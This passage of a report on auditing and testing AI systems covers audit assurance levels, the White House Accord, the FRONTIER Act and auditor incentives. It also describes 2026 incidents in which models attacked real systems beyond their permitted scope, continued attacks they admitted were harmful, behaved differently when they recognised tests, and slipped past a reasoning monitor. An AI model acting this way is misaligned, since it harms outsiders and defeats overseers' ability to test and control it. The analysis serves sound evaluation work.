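| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

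At AAL-1, an auditor might report that she tested a system for three weeks and found no evidence that it could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. She would have relied heavily on the company's account of its training and safeguards. Readers could infer little from her conclusion about the company's other models, and some professions wouldn't call this an audit.

AAL-2 auditors rely less on the company's word. They repeat a sample of its internal tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They can also interview staff to find out whether the company has ever delayed a release under its written rule about risky releases. These checks should catch a company that reported only its favourable results, but not one that kept a whole project out of the samples.

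At AAL-3, auditors can look at anything and watch major decisions as the company makes them. At AAL-4, they assume the company may be trying to deceive them. Several independent teams check one another's work, inspectors arrive unannounced, and specialists destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Few customers would need this much certainty, but the United States and China might if they agreed on safety standards and didn't trust each other to follow them.

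Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 "the peak of current practices in AI" and judge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In their view, even the best outside examinations in January 2026 relied heavily on what the developer chose to tell the auditor. The dates in the table are forecasts that depend on investment, so they don't show that anyone has since reached the higher levels.

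The researchers estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. For a company that spends $10 billion on AI over three years, $1 million is 0.01% of the total, so money is probably not the main obstacle for the largest developers.

Secrecy is harder to deal with, because an auditor who can see a model's weights could leak them. Other industries have ways of handling this, such as having a separate team study confidential files in an isolated "clean room" when one company considers buying another. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets an evaluator test a model while each side keeps its material private, but so far only on small systems that aren't in commercial use.

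### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models.

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It should also make sure that they don't break into other systems, as some did in tests earlier in the year.
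2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The board committee is a sensible addition because it would hear bad findings directly from the auditor at Tarnbrook's supplier. If the auditor reported only to the executive in charge of the next release, that executive could delay or suppress them.

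But the Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

The Accord had no deadlines until the White House published some on 3 December, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each of the six companies is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

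Auditors have no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline without having been audited. It would also hire its auditor a month before it needed any standards for the auditor to check. Those standards would be internal, like the pass marks that companies set for themselves under ISO/IEC 42001.

The five dated commitments also don't specify how much the auditor will see or whether the public will learn the result. An audit at AAL-1 would satisfy them, and a weaker one might too. Still, the Accord commits six major developers to hiring an outside auditor, and Brundage and colleagues think wide participation is important because a developer that is alone in paying for audits may lose ground to less careful rivals. No Chinese developers have signed, so some of those rivals remain outside the Accord.

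### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would impose a legal duty on developers instead of relying on their consent. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four other members. Duties would depend on the developer's size, and larger developers would also have to meet the duties of smaller ones.

| Developer | Whom it covers | Main duties |
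|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an independent compliance audit every year |
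| Very large frontier | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The annual audit checks whether a company followed its own framework, while the verifier assesses whether its precautions as a whole are adequate. Suppose Tarnbrook's supplier promises in its framework to test, before every release, whether the model gives help with biological weapons. The auditor would check whether the company ran the test each time, and the verifier would judge whether the test was good enough. A company that followed a weak framework could do well in the audit and badly in the assessment.

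Auditors and verifiers would have a right of access to the staff, systems and unredacted records they reasonably need. The developer could impose security rules, such as requiring auditors to work on its premises, but couldn't make an auditor's payment depend on the findings. It would have to publish a summary of the annual audit and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Verifiers would send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to soften an unfavorable report.

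According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, at first for up to 45 days. Developers that broke the audit rules could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

The best argument for the bill is that it deals with the main weakness of current testing, which is that developers can refuse to be tested or limit what the tester sees. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the bill. The company might also prefer one federal law to several state laws, which the bill would largely block.

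The hardest part would be the verifier's judgement of whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that it contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Suppose one verifier puts the yearly chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people at 1 in 10,000, and another puts it at 1 in 100. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 a year on the first estimate and 10 on the second, and there is no agreed way to decide between them. The verifiers would also have to estimate the benefits. Two competent verifiers could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, whereas the annual audit covers something much easier to check.

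The bill would also take time to have any effect. Officials would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and the largest developers would have up to a year after the first suitable verifier was licensed to hire one. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and officials licensed a suitable verifier as soon as the rules were ready, a developer could wait until about July 2028 to hire one.

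In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the bill since the House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

### Who should write the rules?

An auditor can only be as strict as the rules allow, so it matters who writes the rules. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards for advanced AI. They argue that companies can't be trusted to set rules for their own products, and that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). They also want independent audits to be mandatory.

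The argument for a government standard is strong where a company gains by taking a risk and other people bear most of the harm. Tarnbrook's supplier might release a model a month early to beat a competitor, and its own standard could allow this because its employees wrote it. A government standard would apply equally to the competitor, so neither company would gain by lowering its own standard.

However, the government would first have to know what to require. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because the technical standards weren't ready, and many of those systems are simpler than a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues add that most governments struggle to recruit and retain enough specialists and to keep up with new kinds of model. A standard that took two years to write might require tests that had long been obsolete for current models. The researchers propose that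 private organisations do the auditing while public authorities set baseline standards and supervise the auditors, which is largely compatible with the letter's request.

Several senators were working on legislation in September. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a measure under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. Disclosure is a weaker requirement than an audit, because the company writes the account itself and nobody has to check it against the company's records.

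Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects the firms and fines those that break the rules. An AI version could pay enough to hire people who have trained frontier models and could revise a test within weeks when a new model made it obsolete, both of which government departments find difficult.

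The obvious objection is that the industry would be regulating itself. If the body depended on a few large developers for its money and expertise, it might avoid rules that would delay their products, or write rules that small competitors couldn't afford to follow. FINRA is partly protected from the first problem because brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves its rules. Without a law requiring membership, an AI developer that disliked a ruling could leave. The Accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, but this gives them no power to punish one another.

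### State laws

States can also require developers to undergo outside checks, and some have already regulated frontier AI. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes large developers publish a safety framework, which must explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require an independent audit. New York has passed a related law, the RAISE Act. Brundage and colleagues find that the two laws fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and leave out emotional dependence and other social harms.

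The case for state action is that Congress may not act for years. A state law can also protect people elsewhere, because a developer usually sells the same model across the country. If Illinois required an audit of Tarnbrook's model and the auditor found a serious flaw, fixing it would also benefit customers in Ohio. But if several states each required their own audit, Tarnbrook would have to satisfy auditors with different rules, which might take time away from its own safety work. State officials may also lack the classified information needed to judge some risks, such as those from biological weapons.

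The FRONTIER Act would settle this in favour of a single national system. Rep. Trahan's office says it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risks, third-party audits and verification, or incident reporting. The office cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws that impose such duties. States could still regulate companies that use AI, so New York City's bias audits of hiring tools would probably survive.

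ARI and the other groups instead want Congress to set a minimum that states may exceed. They warn against giving up strong state laws in return for weaker federal ones. The merits of the trade the bill offers depend partly on timing. Large developers would have a year from enactment to arrange their first compliance audit, so if the ban on new state rules took effect immediately, states would lose the power to require an audit up to a year before the first federal one was due.

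## Does passing a test show how a system will behave in use?

Passing a test shows that the tested version of a system rarely or never failed on the cases the testers tried. How well the result predicts behavior in real use depends on how many cases they ran, how closely those cases resemble what users do, and whether anyone has changed the system since.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose Tarnbrook's refund agent now handles 100,000 conversations a day across all of Tarnbrook's clients. Before the release, testers held 5,000 conversations with it and found no failures. The agent may never fail, or it may fail occasionally and the testers happened not to see it.

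If the agent fails in a share *p* of conversations, and the tests are independent of one another, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 5,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/5,000, or 0.06%. At 100,000 conversations a day, that allows up to 60 failures a day.

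| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 60 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

The agent's true failure rate may be well below the bound, or even zero. But if the testers had found one failure in their 5,000 conversations, the bound would rise to about 0.095%, or 95 failures a day.

Whether 60 failures a day is acceptable depends on the failure. A shop could tolerate 60 clumsy answers a day, but not 60 customers seeing somebody else's address. To show with the same confidence that a failure happens no more than once a year, or once in 36.5 million conversations, the testers would need to run about 110 million tests without seeing that failure. For rare and serious failures, Tarnbrook therefore also needs safeguards that work whatever the model does, such as a payment system that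 blocks large refunds.

### When the tests differ from real use

The calculation assumes that the 5,000 test conversations are a random sample of the conversations customers will have, and that the testers notice every failure. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true.

Testers often write a limited number of scenarios and run each one many times. If Tarnbrook's testers ran 50 scenarios 100 times each, and the agent's failures depend mostly on the scenario, the runs are closer to 50 independent tests than to 5,000. The bound is then about 6%.

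Failures can also go unnoticed, particularly when software marks the results. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an AI monitor to check whether the models it tests cheated by breaking the rules or going outside the task. It treats the counts as lower limits because the monitor may miss some cases. If Tarnbrook's checker catches only four in five failures, 5,000 tests with no detected failures are still consistent with a failure rate of 0.075%.

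Sometimes a system passes because the test is faulty. NIST describes AI agents that solved test tasks using information they wouldn't have in the real setting. Such an agent gets the right answer without showing the ability the testers wanted to measure. NIST uses secret test data in its own evaluations, but this helps only if the agent can't find the answer elsewhere.

The most important assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Suppose 2% of customers write in clumsy English, none of the test conversations included such English, and the agent wrongly refuses a refund to one in ten of these customers. It would then fail 200 times a day, more than three times the supposed maximum. Running another 50,000 tests of the same kind would lower the calculated maximum but would not reveal the problem.

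Attackers make the mismatch worse by looking for messages that the testers didn't try. In a month-long public contest in 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 AI models and succeeded 62,000 times, or in about 3.4% of attempts, according to Gray Swan (2025), the security company that ran it with UK AISI. If every attempt independently had that chance of success, 20 attempts would give an attacker about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can do better because they can build on the methods that work and drop the rest.

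Attackers can also share what works. A sentence that tricks Tarnbrook's agent into paying a refund may be so odd that no ordinary customer would write it, so it would add almost nothing to the failure rate in a random sample. Once someone posts it on a forum, 500 people may send it on the same day. Random tests can put an upper limit on the rate of accidental failures, but testing for attacks requires people who search for weaknesses and report how much effort it took to find one.

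### What the tests missed in 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The models were supposed to attack a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

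Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly called their surroundings a simulation, so the company concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. On 9 September it revised this explanation and added a fourth incident, which its first search of about 141,000 test records had missed.

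One experiment in particular undermined the original account. Researchers showed fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 the information the model had received during its incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in its written reasoning at only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task. The company also said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about a model's beliefs from the model's own statements.

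Anthropic's most important admission, for anyone who relies on tests, is that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Its assessment before the June release rated Mythos 5's behaviour roughly level with that of Opus 4.8, an earlier model, and better than that of most other Claude models. Anthropic also reported occasional reckless or destructive actions in the same assessment, so the testers had seen a milder form of the problem.

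After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated security exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8. The two models had looked similar in the June tests, which didn't include such a situation. Anthropic says it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

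These results don't suggest that a refund agent is likely to start breaking into computers, because the models had been told to carry out a cyberattack and ran without the filters that Anthropic puts on its public products. Anthropic says those filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The lesson for certification is that a large and serious programme of tests can miss a dangerous behaviour if nobody thinks of the situation that brings it out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, its report on that model's tests, raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

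### Answering well and acting well

UK AISI had a separate incident in July, also during security tests. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gave the models internet access and switched off some safety filters to find out what they could do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

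The institute's researchers then tested whether better information would have stopped the model (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They edited a summary of the model's earlier work to add evidence that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise, then let the model continue from there in a simulation. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be harmful and out of scope.

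With about four edits or more, the model answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with 16 edits, it went ahead with the attack in every run. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently continued in situations where they said, when asked, that continuing would harm real people.

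This is strong evidence against relying on a model's answers about its own conduct. Tarnbrook's testers could ask the refund agent whether it may refund a sofa after the deadline, and it might correctly answer no. To find out whether it would issue the refund anyway, they need to test it with a persistent customer who has missed the deadline and give it access to a test version of the payment system.

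### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. If a model behaves more safely in tests than in use, its test results will make it look safer than it is.

The problem became important when newer models did better than Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated security exercises and measured how often each tried to complete an attack on an outsider. Four of the models were also in Anthropic's September exercise.

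| Model | Any severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempt to complete an attack on an outsider (UK AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 did by far the worst of the four in both tests, but the failure rates for Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of about 100. One reason is that Anthropic counted a wider range of actions, including faking an identity. Anthropic also cautions that its test software actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, so its rates are probably higher than a fixed set of tests would give. Readers can learn little from a failure rate unless they know what counted as a failure and how hard the testers tried to provoke one.

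Anthropic and UK AISI also differ on why the newer models improved. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while UK AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test.

There is some evidence on each side. Anthropic found that additional alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends, reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Claude models considered it much more often and misbehaved less. Awareness may not have caused the improvement, because a model can recognise a test and still behave as it would have anyway, but the researchers couldn't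 attribute the lower rates to better alignment with any confidence.

It is easier to measure whether a system recognizes a test than how that recognition changes its behavior. In Anthropic's tests of the later Mythos 5.2, a review of the model's internal workings linked recognition of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), reports these figures and objects that Anthropic says little about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

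If the model inside Tarnbrook's agent recognised 43% of the 5,000 clean tests as tests, and would have behaved well in those cases simply because it recognised them, only the other 2,850 provide evidence about normal use. The 3/n bound then rises from 0.06% to 0.105%, or 105 failures a day. The loss of evidence could be greater than this, because the tests that look most staged are probably the ones with the most serious temptations.

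A model that realises its surroundings are simulated may also behave worse than it would in use, doing things it would not do to real people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs in the UK exercises that its tools' responses were fabricated, so its 32% rate of attempted attacks is hard to interpret. The UK researchers still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, partly because Mythos 5 had wrongly described real people as simulated.

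One remedy is to make tests more realistic. For example, UK AISI has built software that imitates the working environment of a coding agent inside an AI company. Tarnbrook can do this more easily. It can replay messages from past customers, with their permission and without their personal details, and connect the agent to a copy of the payment system that moves no money. A model would have fewer clues that it was being tested than in an exercise where it was asked to attack a network.

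### Changes that void a result

A test result applies to one version of a system with particular tools, permissions and surroundings. A change to any of these can make the result obsolete months before the certificate expires.

A new model version does not reliably behave better than earlier ones. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than two earlier OpenAI models. In the later comparison by Järviniemi and colleagues, the attack rates were 0% for GPT-5.5, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

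GPT-5.5's perfect score would have been a poor guide to how its successors would behave. When the model held back from attacking, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm an attack would do, and a more capable model might overcome those obstacles. Testers should find out why a system passed. A refund agent, for example, could pass a test for improper refunds only because it can't operate the payment system.

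A new version can also improve in one respect and get worse in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model handled long conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but did worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. A single overall score could hide both changes.

**New tools or permissions.** The incidents at Anthropic show how much one permission can matter. If the internet connection had been closed, as the testers intended, the models could have attacked only simulated machines. If Tarnbrook raises the agent's refund limit from £200 to £2,000, the agent may make mistakes as often as before, but each mistake can cost ten times as much, and fraudsters have more reason to look for a weakness. If Tarnbrook lets the agent open attachments, attackers gain a new place to hide instructions.

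Test results also depend on whether a system's safeguards are on. A result obtained with filters on doesn't apply to a customer who switches them off, but testing without filters may exaggerate the danger of the finished product.

An agent that works well for a furniture shop may fail at a pharmacy, where customers ask different questions and a wrong answer can injure someone. The length of the task also matters. In one experiment, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 during the security exercise that only the named targets were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

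A tester who gave the instruction and checked only the next response would have recorded that the model obeyed it well. An agent at work may take hundreds of steps after reading its instructions. The experiment involved one model in an unusual situation, so the percentages won't apply to refunds. Tarnbrook should still test conversations as long as its customers' longest, and check each one from start to finish.

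Not every change requires a full retest. A new colour for the chat window doesn't affect the model's input or what it can do, so the old results should stand. A rewritten refund policy does change the model's input, so Tarnbrook should at least repeat the tests about refunds. Even with AIUC-1's quarterly retests, an agent that handles 100,000 conversations a day could have about nine million conversations on a new model before outsiders tested it.

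### NIST's proof and the need for monitoring

On 9 June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it says supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating in AI security. The proof extends the mathematician Kurt Gödel's reasoning to AI. Gödel's best-known result, published in 1931, is that any consistent set of axioms with clear rules and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Adding one of those statements as a new axiom doesn't solve the problem, because the larger set also leaves some true statements unprovable.

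NIST's conclusion about how to organise security over time is a reason not to treat one approval as permanent. But a general proof like this can't establish how often a particular product will fail, so Tarnbrook can't use it to work out whether its agent will fail 60 times a day or never. The proof also doesn't show that monitoring will catch every failure, or that testing is pointless.

The case for monitoring is also practical. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that an earlier Anthropic model showed its most worrying behaviour only after company staff had begun using it under observation. The institute still considers pre-release tests necessary, but wants more weight given to gradual release, live data, incident handling and repeated authorisation.

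Real use produces evidence quickly. At 100,000 conversations a day, Tarnbrook's agent would have as many conversations in 72 minutes as the testers had in total, and they would be with real customers. But those customers would suffer any failures. Tarnbrook could limit the harm by first sending the new version only 1% of conversations. At a failure rate of 0.06%, it would expect about four failures in the first week instead of 420.

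Monitoring can also miss bad behaviour. Anthropic tried a new monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning after the event, on the records of its incidents. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the targets as simulated on the basis of the model's reasoning. Other monitors, which can block an action before it happens, did detect the behaviour. A reviewer checking a refund agent can compare a sample of refunds with the shop's policy and ignore the agent's stated reasons.

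Continuous monitoring by outsiders, as in the most demanding proposals for auditing frontier developers, would reduce reliance on Tarnbrook's own reviewers. It would also give the outsiders regular access to customers' conversations, so Tarnbrook would have to protect the data and perhaps remove names before sharing it.

### Why tests are still worth running

A failed test is usually more informative than a passed one. If testers get the agent to reveal a customer's address even once, they have shown that it can happen, however few tests they ran. The engineers can then study the conversation, fix the cause and test again. Anthropic has added exercises based on the 2026 incidents to its standard pre-release tests, so it should notice sooner if a future model behaves like Mythos 5 in those situations.

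Tests are also good at detecting common faults. If the refund agent invented a policy in 3% of conversations, 300 suitable tests would have a better than 99.9% chance of exposing the problem. If all 300 tests were clean, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate would be 1%. That would be weak evidence for a system that controls a power station, but useful to a shop whose staff already make a few mistakes in every hundred conversations.

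Finally, tests can distinguish better systems from worse ones. In the UK exercises, models attempted to attack an outsider in anywhere from 0% to 60% of runs, depending on the model. Even if the exercises made every model look somewhat worse than it would in practice, a buyer choosing a model for security work would still have good reason to avoid Mythos 5. Comparisons between low-scoring models are less reliable, particularly if one recognises tests more often. Opus 5.5 scored 0% and Opus 5 scored 1%, but the UK researchers think Opus 5.5's better behaviour may partly reflect greater awareness of being tested.

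## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor?

In most AI audits, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. The company wants a certificate soon, and the auditor wants to be hired again next year. The businesses that will rely on the certificate have no say in this arrangement.

This arrangement can weaken an audit even if nobody is dishonest. Suppose one firm offers to audit the refund agent in twelve days for £18,000, and another in four days for £6,000. If both audits lead to the same certificate, Tarnbrook has little reason to pay for the extra eight days, and the more careful firm must cut its hours or lose the work. AI auditors also have a lot of room to be lenient, for example when judging whether a company's own pass mark is strict enough.

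ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from advising the clients they audit, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier. The best evidence on how much this arrangement matters comes from pollution audits in India.

### The experiment in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire an outside firm to measure their pollution three times a year and report the results to the regulator.

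Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified teams every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees. So many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

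The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts.

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
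- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these repeat visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the others received 40,000 or 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the backcheckers to some plants under the old system. They could then compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

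| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' smoke readings just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheckers' smoke readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of "compliant" readings in audits over backchecks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The first two rows concern particles in boiler smoke, and "just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met this limit, but 59% of the backcheck readings exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the backchecks found no similar cluster, which counts against the innocent explanation that plants cleaned their smoke only as much as the law requires.

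The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants in the reformed system. This suggests that the incentives changed how firms reported, and that the reform didn't just attract more honest firms.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. It had disconnected the utilities of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. Accurate audits would presumably have had less effect if nobody had acted on them.

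Because the researchers introduced all parts of the reform at once, the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in work if plants chose their own auditors. An auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling loses money by doing the job properly.

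The experiment has two other limits as evidence about AI audits. Its central pool held money raised for the study, so it didn't test whether industry would keep paying into such a fund. Also, a smoke reading has an agreed unit and a legal limit, whereas two auditors may disagree about whether an AI agent's answer was wrong. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that qualifications, rotation and the threat of losing a licence may not be enough, because Gujarat already had all three.

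### What happened at Delve

In 2026, accusations against the American startup Delve raised similar doubts about SOC 2 reports. Delve promises that its AI software will get companies through security audits quickly. Two students founded it after dropping out of MIT in 2023, and it soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper.

In March 2026, a former client of the company Delve, writing as DeepDelver (2026), accused it of using a template to generate audit reports, including the auditor's conclusions, for audit firms to sign. The accusation rests largely on a spreadsheet that was publicly accessible in December 2025 and linked to hundreds of clients' reports, most of them drafts.

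DeepDelver found the same stock sentence about device security in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. That much repetition is good reason for suspicion, but it is weak evidence of fraud on its own. Companies often start from a template when they describe their security, and a few of the files were tests filled with random letters.

The auditors' conclusions are stronger evidence. Of the 494 reports, 259 were Type 2 reports, which cover a period instead of a single date. According to DeepDelver, all 259 described the same tests and results. Every one stated that the auditor couldn't test how the company deletes a departing customer's data, because no customer had left, and that there had been no security incidents. The sentence about incidents was missing the same word in every report.

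If each company had a 90% chance of losing no customers during the period, the chance that none of the 259 lost any would be 0.9²⁵⁹, or less than one in 500 billion. Even if each company's chance were 99%, the chance that none lost any would be only about 7%. Somebody therefore very likely copied these conclusions, at least into the drafts.

The accusation of fraud depends on whether the auditors examined the evidence and wrote their own conclusions or adopted the ready-made ones in the drafts they received. DeepDelver says the final reports were the same as the drafts apart from a digital signature, but gives examples from only a few companies. The auditors' working papers would settle the question, because they should show who examined which evidence and when.

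DeepDelver also describes being a client. The platform supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place and a list of ten standard risks, and the client only had to accept them. Delve first asked $15,000 for a SOC 2 audit. When the client mentioned a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and included an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if everything else had been free, $6,000 would have paid only $30 an hour for the penetration test, so the price, as in Gujarat, seemed too low for the work it was supposed to cover.

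### Delve's reply and what followed

Delve denies the central accusation. When clients first received an anonymous warning by email in December, chief executive Karun Kaushik replied that its claims were false, that the spreadsheet held links to draft reports, and that the clients' audit reports were still valid. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that, after the March article, Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Infinity Compliance quotes Delve as saying, "We have never signed an audit report." Delve compares itself to tax preparation software and says independent auditors do the auditing.

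The comparison with tax software only partly helps Delve, because tax software fills in the taxpayer's return but doesn't write the tax inspector's findings. If the drafts contained an auditor's conclusions before the auditor had seen any evidence, Delve's software was doing part of the auditor's job, whoever signed the report.

On 3 April, Delve said its own investigation had found a breach by someone posing as a customer. A breach might explain how documents got out, but not why they were so similar. The next day, Delve confirmed that it had parted ways with Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed it. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*, a summary of a TechCrunch story, adds that Y Combinator no longer lists Delve among its companies.

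Kaushik apologised publicly for shortcomings during a period of rapid growth. He announced a new network of auditors and offered all customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. Several well-known clients, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, said they were moving to competitors. None of this amounts to a finding of fraud. One audit firm that DeepDelver names has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the blog Development Corporate.

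### Who could have noticed?

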